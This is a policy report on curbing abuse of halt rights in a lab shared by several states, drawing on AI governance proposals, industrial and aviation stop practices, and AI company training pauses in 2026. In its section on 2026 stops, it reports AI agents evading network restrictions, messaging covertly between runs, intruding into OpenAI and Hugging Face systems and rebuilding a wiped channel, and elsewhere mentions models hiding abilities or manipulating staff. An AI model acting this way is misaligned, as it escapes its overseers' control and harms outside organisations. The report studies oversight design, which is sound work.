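# How to limit the abuse of unilateral halt rights in a shared AI lab

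## What is a unilateral halt right, and what counts as abusing it?

A shared AI lab is a laboratory that several states own and govern together to develop advanced artificial intelligence. A unilateral halt right lets any one of those states stop the lab's work on a model without the others' agreement. The right exists for emergencies, so that a member that sees something dangerous can act before the others have met. A member can also abuse it to hurt the others, by citing safety when it really wants to slow a rival, win a concession or gain time for its own laboratory. Limits on the right should curb this abuse without slowing emergency stops.

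Shared AI labs exist so far mainly as proposals, such as *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), and there is no public record of a member using a halt right in one. Most of the evidence therefore comes from older institutions that gave someone the power to stop something: treaties, trade law, courts, railways and factories.

A halt, as used here, is a member's order that stops a training run, whatever happens to the order afterwards. A training run is the long computation that turns a large body of data into a model. Thousands of specialised chips work in parallel for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers a little at a time, and engineers save copies along the way. A halt need not destroy anything, because the lab can resume from the last saved copy. The lab does lose time, the cost of idle chips and perhaps its lead over competitors.

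### Why founders might grant the right

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rocket launch, where controllers poll every station and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. The person who objects does not have to persuade anybody. A similar right in a shared lab would make the lab more likely to stop when there is a real danger. If a lab has nine members, and each independently has an even chance of noticing the danger, the chance that all nine miss it is about one in 500. If stopping required a majority, and the members who noticed could not convince the others, the lab would stop only half the time.

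The right may also persuade states that distrust each other to share a lab. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares shared control to a hiring committee, which usually rejects a candidate whom one member strongly opposes, because a team works better when nobody wants to leave. In a shared lab, a member that leaves may build a competing system. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a halt right with a narrower purpose. Leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches in the data centres in case the United States tried to take over the project.

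*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on chips that can verify or enforce rules about their own use, gives a reason that is in some tension with these. It treats a mutual veto over AI development as leverage. Lagging states would seldom use the veto, but holding it would let them press the leaders to slow down or share technology.

Whether a halt counts as abuse depends on why the founders granted the right. A state that halts a run until it gets access to a model is abusing the right if the founders granted it for safety, and using it as intended if they granted it as a bargaining chip. Neither reading seems absurd to me, but a lab has to pick one.

 

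The purpose of the halt right here is safety. Founders who also want to use it for leverage, or for protection against a takeover, would have to write those uses into the lab's charter separately.

Any version of the right has drawbacks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that vetoes over large training runs could give enormous power to every state or body that holds one. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* says that partners who shut down a shared system too often make it useless, and so not worth sharing. It recommends that access to the shutdown mechanism be revocable when abuse is suspected. Among states, revocation is a blunt remedy, because a member that loses the right also loses much of its reason to stay.

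### An example with nine members

The rest of this report uses an invented example in which nine states own a lab. Each day that the lab's current training run stands idle costs $10 million. Any member can order a halt, and a first halt lasts 14 days, so it costs $140 million. One small member holds a 3% stake and has a rival laboratory at home. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what a real halt would cost.

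If the members share losses in proportion to their stakes, the small member loses $4.2 million of the $140 million by halting, and the other eight lose $135.8 million, or about $32 for every dollar the small member loses.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a test suggests that the half-trained model is hiding some of its abilities. It is a justified halt if the danger is real and the small member halts the run because of it. It is an honest false alarm if the member halts in good faith but the test result turns out to come from a fault in the test. It is a pretextual halt if the member cites the test but halts to give its own laboratory two weeks. If the danger is real but no member halts, or the halt ends too soon, it is a missed stop.

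These labels mix whether the danger was real with why the member acted. A member can halt work for a bad reason when the danger happens to be real. Under the definition used here, that halt is still pretextual, even though the lab is better off for it. Anyone who reviews halts afterwards has to decide whether to judge the motive or the danger.

Limits meant to prevent pretextual halts can also prevent necessary ones. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of legal powers to stop machines and AI systems, finds both misuse and non-use of escalator stop buttons. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. As an example of misuse, one British train operator recorded 219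 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or roughly 19 minutes each. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks, and it ordered prominent signs only after a rider died, strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

The comparison applies to that trade-off but not much else. A prankster is usually anonymous and gains very little. In a shared lab, everyone would know which state had ordered the halt but not its reason, and that state might gain a great deal.

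### Why motive is hard to observe

A false alarm isn't good evidence of bad faith, because well-meaning members can also misjudge a run. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) model a group in which each member can launch or spoil a project alone, and everyone cares only about the common good but judges the project's value with some random error. If each member has a chance p of wrongly judging a sound run to be dangerous, the chance that at least one of N members does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With nine members and a p of 5%, that chance is 37%.

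The formula assumes independent errors. Nine governments that read the same test report would share some of their mistakes, so the true figure would probably be lower. Each honest member could also correct for the problem by considering why the other eight, having seen their own evidence, have not halted. In Bostrom and colleagues' standard case, the best threshold for acting alone rises from 0.54 standard deviations with two agents to 1 with four. But that case assumes that good and bad surprises are equally large. A lab that feared an irreversible catastrophe would want its members to halt at a lower threshold.

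How often a member halts work does not reveal its motive either. Frequent stops may mean vigilant supervision, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, or weak controls earlier in the process. A member that halts work three times in a year could be obstructing the project, or it could be the only member that reads the test results.

Mixed motives are probably normal. Bostrom and colleagues mention vetoes in the United Nations Security Council, some of which presumably reflect national interests and others honest disagreement about the common good. Governments often defend their vetoes as serving the common good. In 2011, for example, the United States vetoed a resolution on Israeli settlements, arguing that it would impede peace talks. Within a single government, safety experts may worry about a test result while the industry ministry welcomes the delay, and the minister who signs the halt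 may not know which consideration was decisive.

Outsiders may learn little about a stop even after it has ended. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the safeguards but, according to Perez, disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable capability. Global access returned on 1 July, after the company trained a classifier to block the bypass. The case is a poor guide to how states would treat one another, because it involved a government ordering a company under its own jurisdiction to restrict finished models. Still, the public record is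 consistent with a justified stop, an honest overreaction or some other purpose.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that if a member truthfully reports, without being able to prove it, that a model has tried to deceive its testers, other states may suspect a trick to make them too cautious.

### The main forms of abuse

The clearest abuse is halting the shared run to help a member's own national lab. For example, the small member's lab expects to finish a competing model in three weeks, so the member halts the shared run for 14 days over an ambiguous test result. The halt costs the member 4.2 million dollars and delays a much larger competitor.

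A member can also use a halt to bargain. It stops the run, then privately tells the other governments that its worries would ease if the lab put the next data centre on that member's territory. Each day they refuse costs the lab another 10 million dollars.

Repeated short halts are harder to catch. Seven halts of two days each, on slightly different grounds, add up to the same 14 idle days, and each ends before anybody has examined it. US courts met a related difficulty, which doesn't depend on bad faith, after the Deepwater Horizon oil blowout. The Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling, and a district court blocked it with an injunction. The department then replaced it with a new moratorium that had much the same effect, and the court held the department in contempt. Perez explains that an appeals court overturned the contempt finding because it read the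 injunction as covering only the first moratorium. A lab that can end one halt but has no rule about the next one on the same grounds would be in a similar position.

A member can abuse its halt right by saving up a concern until a halt would cost the lab more, even if the concern is genuine. Suppose the small member has had a real but minor worry for weeks. It waits to halt until the lab has rented extra computing capacity for ten days, which the lab must pay for whether or not it uses it.

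Finally, two members can take turns. One orders a 14-day halt, and the other orders its own on the day the first ends. After two halts each, the run has been idle for 56 days at a cost of 560 million dollars, and neither member's record looks unusual on its own.

### Five limits and one test

Five kinds of limit might restrain these abuses:

1. A halt that lapses takes effect at once but ends on a fixed date unless other members extend it in a confirming vote.
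2. A written justification obliges the halting member, the one that ordered the halt, to set out the danger and its evidence.
3. Independent technical review puts the stated grounds before a review panel of experts who do not answer to any member.
4. A halt budget fixes the number of halts that one member may order in a given period.
5. A cost for the halting member makes halting expensive, for example through a bond, which is money that the member deposits and can lose if the lab judges the halt abusive.

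Some AI governance proposals already include measures similar to the lapsing halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let a technical body make quick changes that lapse unless an executive council later approves them. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend.

The timing of a limit also matters. Screening is a check that a halt must pass before it takes effect, while a sanction is a penalty the lab imposes after judging a halt abusive. A review panel could do the screening, or it could decide afterward whether a halt was abusive.

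The test for every limit has three parts. The first is how much time the limit adds between a member's decision to halt and the moment the chips stop. The second is whether it makes pretexts harder to sustain or less profitable. The third is whether it causes missed stops, either because an honest member hesitates to halt or because a halt expires while the danger remains.

Pretexts and missed stops are hard to reduce together, because an honest member with thin evidence and a dishonest member with a good excuse may send the lab nearly identical orders. An evidence standard strict enough to block the dishonest member's order will then block the honest member's too. The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. A pretextual halt in the nine-member lab wastes 140 million dollars. Nobody can put a comparable figure on a missed stop, and if the danger is grave enough, preventing several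 pretexts would not make up for one missed stop.

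## What do current plans for shared AI labs say about halts?

Plans for a lab owned by several states contain almost nothing to stop a member from halting work in bad faith. Two related proposals address the problem, but one concerns a project that the US government would run alone, and the other would put rules into AI chips. Seven European states launched a joint lab in December 2026 but still have to set up the bodies that will run it.

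### Who can stop the work

The closest thing to a unilateral halt right is in Forethought's plan for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches that guard against an American takeover. The plan suggests the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as founders. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries.

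Forethought does not specify whether one leader could use a switch alone, or whether a switch would stop a single training run or a whole data centre. The more natural reading is that one leader could act alone, since a switch that needed American consent would be useless against the United States. But a switch that required any three of the other eight leaders to agree would also work without American consent, and it would be much harder to abuse.

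The voting rules help explain why the other founders would want kill switches. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the other members could never outvote it. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought's examples of major decisions include deploying a model and releasing its weights (the numbers that training produces), but not stopping or restarting a training run. This omission is surprising because Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable. If a pause counts as an ordinary decision, the United States could order or end one by its own vote, while any other founder would have to use a kill switch.

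The 2023 MAGIC proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues makes stopping a duty of the lab rather than a right of its members. MAGIC would be the only lab in the world allowed to train the most advanced models. Its staff would need ways to abort a training run at signs of dangerous capabilities, and they would have to prove their models safe before building more capable ones. If they could not, the lab would stop building and wait for new evidence. A worried member would have less need for an emergency stop, because whoever wanted to continue would have to prove it was safe. But someone would still have to decide whether the proof was good enough, and the proposal contains no voting rule for that decision and no halt right for any member.

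*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) would let far more people stop a run, although it concerns a project controlled by the US government. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt training at once if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger. They would need only one designated senior colleague to carry out the order. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

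The president could also order a halt alone. The data centre would have no connection to outside networks, so a remote switch would not work and the president would also have to go through the designated colleague. Forethought's kill switches might have the same problem. If a shared lab disconnected its data centres from outside networks for security, a prime minister in Tokyo would need someone on site to act, and half of the sites would be in the country the switches are supposed to restrain.

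In *Part III* of their series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a chip design that would let one party stop AI work without ordering a halt. A small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, would all have to digitally sign any change to the rules built into the chips. Each version of the rules would expire, for example after three months, and a chip with expired rules would lock itself. An approver could therefore stop everyone by refusing to sign the next version.

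This would be far too slow for an emergency. If an approver noticed a danger the day after an update, the chips could keep running for nearly three months. Aarne and Petrie suggest early versions might last only a month, but even then the average wait would be about two weeks. The veto is also much broader than a halt in a shared lab, because it would lock every chip under the agreement, not just those training the worrying model.

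### What limits misuse

Forethought proposes no limit on how leaders use the switches. The main text of its plan does not require a leader to give reasons, set a date on which a shutdown ends, or penalise a leader who acts in bad faith, and the accompanying draft treaty leaves out the switches altogether. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong, so these omissions are probably not deliberate.

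If founders copied the plan as it stands, its gaps would let the small member in the nine-state example stop the run for 30 days, at a cost of $300 million, without breaking any rule. The others might try to punish it under the project's general enforcement powers. But the draft treaty treats enforcement as a major decision, which requires two-thirds of the votes, and no group of members could reach that share without the United States.

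Another part of the plan could make a bad-faith halt last longer. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt each model's weights and give every founder a part, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. Forethought does not discuss how this would affect a restart after a shutdown. If engineers had to decrypt the weights again before they could resume, any four of the nine founders could keep the lab closed by refusing.

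The opposite danger is that the United States overrides an honest halt. Treating every restart as a major decision would help, but perhaps less than it seems. Companies may buy up to 23% of the project's equity without getting votes. If they bought the full 23% and the count left their shares out, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The only remaining check would be the separate requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree, which the draft treaty omits.

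MAGIC and Forethought's plan would both give members less reason to halt the shared run to help their own national labs, because both restrict training elsewhere. MAGIC's members would ban large training runs outside the project. Members of Forethought's project would need its approval, and would have to accept oversight, before they trained a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations. Such thresholds may soon be too high, because better algorithms let smaller runs produce powerful models. Hausenloy and colleagues accept this and would lower MAGIC's threshold over time, but a member could still run a competing project just below the current threshold. A ban on outside training also would not stop a member from halting work in order to bargain.

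In a footnote, Hastings-Woodhouse considers people who might sabotage the project while claiming to be worried about safety. She would let anyone stop a run, but others would decide whether it stayed stopped. An employee who halted training might have to send a written justification to the compliance and risk teams within an hour. If the threat looked credible, the case would go to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. A longer pause would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision. In the nine-member lab, an hour of idle chips would cost about $420,000, compared with $140 million for a 14-day halt.

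Hastings-Woodhouse also considers a stricter version, in which employees could only request a pause and the compliance or risk team would quickly review the request. Whether that is safe depends on how fast a model could escape control. She writes that the idea of an AI improving itself to a radically superhuman level within hours or even minutes is speculative but can't be ruled out. She thinks the most cautious policy is to let all staff stop a run immediately and accept some risk of sabotage.

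One precedent suggests that a one-hour deadline might be workable. In its first year, CRITIC, the US government's channel for urgent intelligence, cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department runs drills that aim for under ten minutes. But judging a message is harder than delivering it, and nine governments would presumably take longer than one.

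The bigger problem is that these limits depend on a chain of command, and member states have no manager who can overrule them. The president is the closest equivalent to a member state in Hastings-Woodhouse's project, and her plan includes no report, deadline or sign-off for a halt that the president orders. A shared lab could give its board authority over all the members, just as Hastings-Woodhouse gives her project's board authority over the staff, but some states might then decide that the halt right was no longer worth much.

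Her rules for restarting could also undo some of the protection. Technical staff would have to convince the board that resuming training was safe, and she suggests that the board might need a supermajority to agree. It isn't clear whether these rules would apply to a pause that nobody senior had approved. If they did, a saboteur would need the support of only a minority of the board to keep the run stopped, such as two of five members under a two-thirds rule.

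Aarne and Petrie worry about a state that has secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips. It could refuse to sign the next update, which would halt everyone else's chips while its own kept working. They propose letting some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current rules. Each approver could still veto new rules, but none could shut everything down alone.

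The right fraction is hard to choose. If an extension needed only one signature, an approver could publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If it needed a majority and there were only three approvers, two could together make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie also mention an arrangement in which a licence from any one of several states keeps a chip running, so all of them must agree before it stops. In a shared lab, that would make pretextual halts very difficult, but it would also let one reckless member keep a dangerous run going.

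Aarne and Petrie offer a fallback that would make a veto less damaging. A chip with expired rules would switch to a stricter baseline ruleset instead of locking completely. The baseline would always allow small computations, and might also allow people to keep using finished models while research on new ones stopped. Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very difficult to build into early chips. A shared lab could borrow the idea without special hardware by letting a halt stop the training run while engineers continued to test the last saved copy. The halt would then waste less, and the tests might show whether the halting member was right.

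Another way to weaken a veto is to require fewer votes once a set time has passed. Forethought based its plan on Intelsat, an organisation that several states founded in 1964 to own and run a global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and important decisions needed a further 12.5% from other members. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5%, so the European members could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

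Forethought did not carry Intelsat's 60-day rule into its AGI plan, and the rule would need changes before it suited a halt. Intelsat's members could delay new decisions, whereas a halt interrupts work already under way. Sixty idle days would cost the nine-member lab $600 million. Intelsat also made most of its decisions unanimously, so its history offers little evidence of how well the rule would work among members who distrusted each other.

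### A European lab that has yet to write its rules

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), the French presidency's announcement, describes an open, non-profit research lab with more than €1 billion in initial resources. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and the German technology company Schwarz Digits, have initially committed €800 million over five years. The states plan to add 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, enough to keep about 11,400 processors running continuously. The lab will focus on research that is too long-term for private investors and needs too much computing power for universities.

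The seven states are preparing a European digital infrastructure consortium to pool their computing power, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The consortium would be a shareholder in the lab, a non-profit European company that would hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. Neither body exists yet, and Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* gives 2027 as the planned start.

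Libnanews mentions no right for a state to halt a project. Under this structure, a government would influence the lab mainly through the consortium, so the consortium's voting rules would largely determine whether one state could stop a project.

Each state may also have the cruder option of no longer lending its computers. The effect would depend on how many hours each country provides and where the machines are, and Libnanews reports that the launch document settles neither. A state that withdrew its machines in the middle of a run could stop the work without citing safety or any other reason. Rules that covered only formal halts would not apply to such a withdrawal, here or in any other shared lab that trained its models on its members' hardware.

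| Plan | Who can stop work | Limits on abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's international AGI project | Leaders of all founding members, through kill switches; probably also the United States, by ordinary vote | None on the switches; a ban on outside training weakens one motive |
| MAGIC, from Hausenloy and colleagues | The lab itself; no halt right for single members | No specific limit; a ban on outside training weakens one motive |
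| Hastings-Woodhouse's US government project | Any technical employee; the president | For employees, a report within about an hour and approval from more senior people as the pause goes on; for the president, none |
| Aarne and Petrie's chip rules | Any approver, by refusing to renew the rules | Other approvers can extend the old rules; possibly a baseline ruleset |
| European Future AI Initiative | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |

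## What happens to safety stops when stopping is penalised?

Every limit on halts gives a member some reason to hesitate before it stops a run. Evidence from factories, oil platforms, cockpits and a hospital suggests that people already hesitate a great deal, even where their employer promises not to punish them. They expect a colleague to get angry, doubt that anyone will act, or fail to recognise the danger. Formal penalties would give them another reason to hesitate. But a state with a rival laboratory might profit from a false alarm, which workers seldom do, so some of what works on a factory floor would fail in a shared lab.

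### The cord at Toyota

A worker on a Toyota assembly line who spots a problem pulls the andon cord or presses a button to call for help. The line keeps moving at first. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) explains that a team leader arrives before the current work cycle ends and helps to fix or contain the problem. If they can't do so before the vehicle reaches a fixed position, the line stops. Afterwards the plant looks for the cause. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that nobody may punish the worker for pulling the cord.

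The worker needs no permission to stop the line, and the team leader can prevent a stop by solving the problem in time. A plant can therefore handle two thousand calls for help a week, even though that many long stops would ruin it.

That was roughly the number at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, according to BBC figures that Lean Blog (2007) quoted. At Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, workers pulled the cord twice a week. Ford had tried hard to copy the system, working with former Georgetown staff for a couple of years before the plant opened and creating team leaders to answer the calls (Lean Blog, *Did Ford’s Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?*, 2026). The BBC blamed "generations of mistrust" between workers and managers.

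That explanation is plausible, but the BBC did not compare it with others, and there is only one figure for each plant. Differences in size or output could explain some of the thousandfold gap, but hardly all of it.

### Permission that workers don't use

US law gives offshore oil workers a similar power. 30 CFR 250.1930, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires companies to give all personnel the authority and responsibility to stop work "without fear of reprisal" when they see an imminent danger. A danger qualifies if one could reasonably expect it to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm, so workers don't need proof that harm will occur.

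Workers who are allowed to stop unsafe work often don't. In 2010 the RAD Group, a training consultancy, surveyed more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries. According to its press release, the survey focused heavily on oil and gas. EHS Today's *A Study of Safety Intervention* (2011) reports that 97% of respondents worked under a policy that let them stop unsafe work, but that they intervened in only 39% of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw.

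Few seem to have blamed their supervisors for their silence. About 25% said they usually kept quiet because the other person would become defensive or angry, and about 20% because speaking up would make no difference. Their experience partly supported both beliefs. Colleagues reacted defensively to 27% of interventions and angrily to 16%. In about a fifth of cases they carried on, and more than half the time they later went back to the unsafe behaviour.

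These figures concern correcting a colleague, which is a smaller step than shutting down a drilling operation, and the survey was not limited to American platforms. The RAD Group sells training, so it benefits from concluding that workers lack the skill to intervene. The evidence for the Gulf of Mexico itself is even weaker. In a workshop summary from National Academies Press, a speaker named Macrae describes workers there as very compliant and disinclined to question authority, but this is one observer's impression.

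Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) found in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* that whether workers stop depends on their circumstances as well as their willingness. In the focus groups, job security, support from managers and agreement among colleagues about the risk all mattered.

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports a three-month study of a water utility, during which one of the researchers rode along with six repair crews. The crews stopped jobs often and thought little of it, usually because they could hand the job to another crew. They saw this as finding the best way to get the work done, not as a safety decision. Written procedures sometimes made them consider stopping but rarely led them to do it, because the next crew would have faced the same obstacle.

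A lab could make halts more ordinary in the same way by keeping other work ready for the idle chips. If that work recovered half the value of the lost time, a 14-day halt in the nine-member lab would cost $70 million instead of $140 million. The smaller loss would make an honest halt easier to justify and reduce a member's leverage when it halts in order to bargain. It would not stop a member from halting to delay the run itself.

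### Pilots who land anyway

When a landing is going wrong, pilots can "go around", which means breaking off the approach, climbing and trying again. Airline policies typically require this when an approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too far off its path below a set height. In a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, Blajev and Curtis (2017) estimate that pilots go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Out of 100,000 approaches, roughly 4,000 would be unstable, and pilots would break off about 120 of those.

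Fear of punishment explains very little of why pilots land from unstable approaches. In a survey of 2,340 pilots, only 3% to 7%, depending on the group, said their company reprimanded pilots for going around, while 43% to 50% said it reprimanded them for continuing an unstable approach. If anything, these incentives favoured going around. The pilots also rated the influence of company pressure to land at about 1.2 on a four-point scale.

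Pilots remembered unstable approaches as more dangerous when they had gone around than when they had continued to land. The researchers took pilots who had done both in the past five years and randomly assigned each of them to recall one event or the other. On a six-point scale, those who recalled a go-around rated the risk at 4.20 on average, and those who recalled a landing rated it at 2.36. Across the whole survey, 56% of the pilots who described a go-around remembered someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those who described a landing.

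Memory could be exaggerating these differences. Pilots have a reason to remember an approach as dangerous if they broke it off, and as manageable if they landed without trouble. But pilots who had continued tended to regret it, which would be surprising if they were only defending their choice.

Not every continued approach should have been stopped, either. Crews report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, and many pilots consider the official criteria unrealistic. Blajev and Curtis argue that pilots tend to ignore a rule that covers conditions they don't consider unsafe. If a lab listed every odd test result as grounds for a halt, its members could well ignore that rule too.

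Low compliance isn't inevitable. A couple of airlines told the project off the record that their rates were close to 100%. Blajev and Curtis think automated alerts could be the most effective improvement, because an alarm leaves pilots less to interpret and spares junior officers from having to contradict the captain.

### A hospital that asked for more alarms

Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle adapted Toyota's system in 2002. A survey that year had found that most employees expected to be punished or lose their jobs if they reported their own mistakes. According to Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, however, some managers feared that medical errors were so common that if staff stopped the line for each one, the hospital might never restart it.

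Senior executives had to respond to each alert immediately. At first an alert had to concern a "significant" event, and staff and executives argued so long over what was significant that it delayed fixing the problem. Nurses feared doctors' anger, and some staff had stopped reporting because their reports had never led to anything.

In November 2004 a patient named Mary McClinton died after a radiologist unknowingly injected her with antiseptic. There were several bowls of clear liquid in the room, and a technician had filled the syringe from the wrong one. Before the accident, people had come in, seen the setup and wondered whether it was safe, but had not acted on their doubts. In February 2005 the hospital dropped the "significant" threshold and began sorting alerts by severity instead. About 1% were red, the most serious category. Most of the rest were minor, including one about an outdated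 tuna sandwich.

By the end of 2014 staff were raising an average of 879 alerts a month, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*. If the proportion of red alerts had stayed the same, about nine of those would have been red.

One early case probably did more for the system than any policy. A nurse refused to start chemotherapy before the patient had had two required tests, and reported the doctor who had told her to go ahead. When the doctor then shouted at her over the phone, the chief of cancer services raised an alert about him, and the hospital took him off duty while it investigated. A shared lab would find it much harder to penalise retaliation. Its charter could forbid members to retaliate against a state that halts a run, but a government that delays a trade deal in revenge doesn't have to give its real reason.

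All this is the hospital's own account, and a count of alerts does not show how much harm they prevented. The hospital also made several other changes, including tying executives' pay to safety and, by 2009, requiring staff to raise alerts, as *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* (2009) reports. So we cannot tell how much of the increase came from reducing fear.

### When the objector has to prove the danger

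On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They worried that the forecast cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters and let hot gas escape. They had evidence from earlier flights but couldn't show at what temperature a seal would fail. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it after a private discussion. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

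Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the presidential commission on the Challenger disaster that the engineers had been expected to prove the launch unsafe. Normally they had to show that a launch was safe. Past success had probably made the warning signs easier to discount. Blajev and Curtis see a similar "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a departure from the rules as normal, in the shuttle disasters and in unstable aircraft approaches.

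A demand for proof can prevent a stop even if nobody is punished. Suppose a danger in the nine-member lab would do $100 billion of damage and a 14-day halt would prevent it. The halt costs $140 million, so it is worth ordering if the chance that the danger is real is above 0.14%. A member that had to show the danger was more likely than not would need a probability about 350 times higher. The figures are invented, but any very large harm gives a similar result. The lab could ask for better evidence after the chips had stopped, much as a state that restricts a food on incomplete evidence is expected under trade law to look for more.

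### Stops at AI companies in 2026

AI companies can halt their own training without asking anyone, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both did. Nobody outside could punish them for it, although a company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors. Both companies took a good deal of time to understand what had happened.

Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that were supposed to be separate. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May. According to a UN-mandated panel whose findings Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise, the engineers did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. At one point OpenAI wiped the agents' message board,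 but the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting.

The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

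The September stop came faster. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that on 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), linked the pause to incidents over the summer, so the trigger is not entirely clear. OpenAI set no fixed length for the pause and would resume training when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

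After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Some dated back to April, but Anthropic disclosed them only on 30 July. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

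We cannot tell from this record whether commercial pressure slowed either company. The handling of the May traffic looks more like a failure to recognise a danger than a reluctance to act on one. The same could easily happen in a shared lab. A government cannot halt a run over traffic it never sees, so its halt right would be worth little unless its experts could read the lab's logs.

### How much of this applies to states

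A worker who pulls the cord without cause gains a short rest at most. The small member in the nine-state example pays $4.2 million for a 14-day halt, so a false halt is profitable if the delay is worth more than that to its national laboratory. Hardly anyone in these workplaces stood to gain like that from stopping, so we can't tell from their experience whether a promise of no blame would still work if someone did. A shared lab also couldn't treat frequent halts as a sign of trust, as Toyota can with cord pulls, because each pull costs Toyota little.

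The evidence that people acting in good faith hesitate to call a stop probably applies to governments too, though the percentages can't be assumed to carry over. A ministry may care less about embarrassment than a lone worker facing an angry colleague, but it has more powerful partners to offend, and its technical experts have to convince a minister before anything stops. Pilots continue unstable approaches even when their employers want them to abort the landing, and a government that could lose a bond over an honest mistake has even more reason to wait.

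A shared lab could keep a narrower promise of no blame that covers mistakes but not lies. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something similar for decisions at AI companies, where reviewers would judge the evidence and reasoning behind a decision and not how it turned out. The lab would still need a way to tell a lie from a mistake.

Toyota's short interval before a stop could also help. A member would raise an alarm, and the run would stop if the lab's engineers had not resolved the concern within, say, an hour. A baseless alarm that the engineers answered in time would barely disrupt the lab's work and would not benefit a rival. But the lab would have to settle who decides that a concern has been resolved. If the engineers decide, the member has lost its halt right, and if the member decides, it can refuse every answer and get its halt an hour later. For a danger that could escape control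 within minutes, the member would need to be able to skip the interval.

Automatic alerts may suit states even better than they suit pilots. Before a run began, the members could agree on events that would stop it, whoever noticed them. An honest government would not need the courage to stop a run alone, and a rival would have less control over when it stopped. The lab would still need halts for dangers nobody had foreseen. But a rule that stopped a run whenever an agent sent unauthorised traffic might have stopped OpenAI's agents in May, before anyone understood what the traffic meant.

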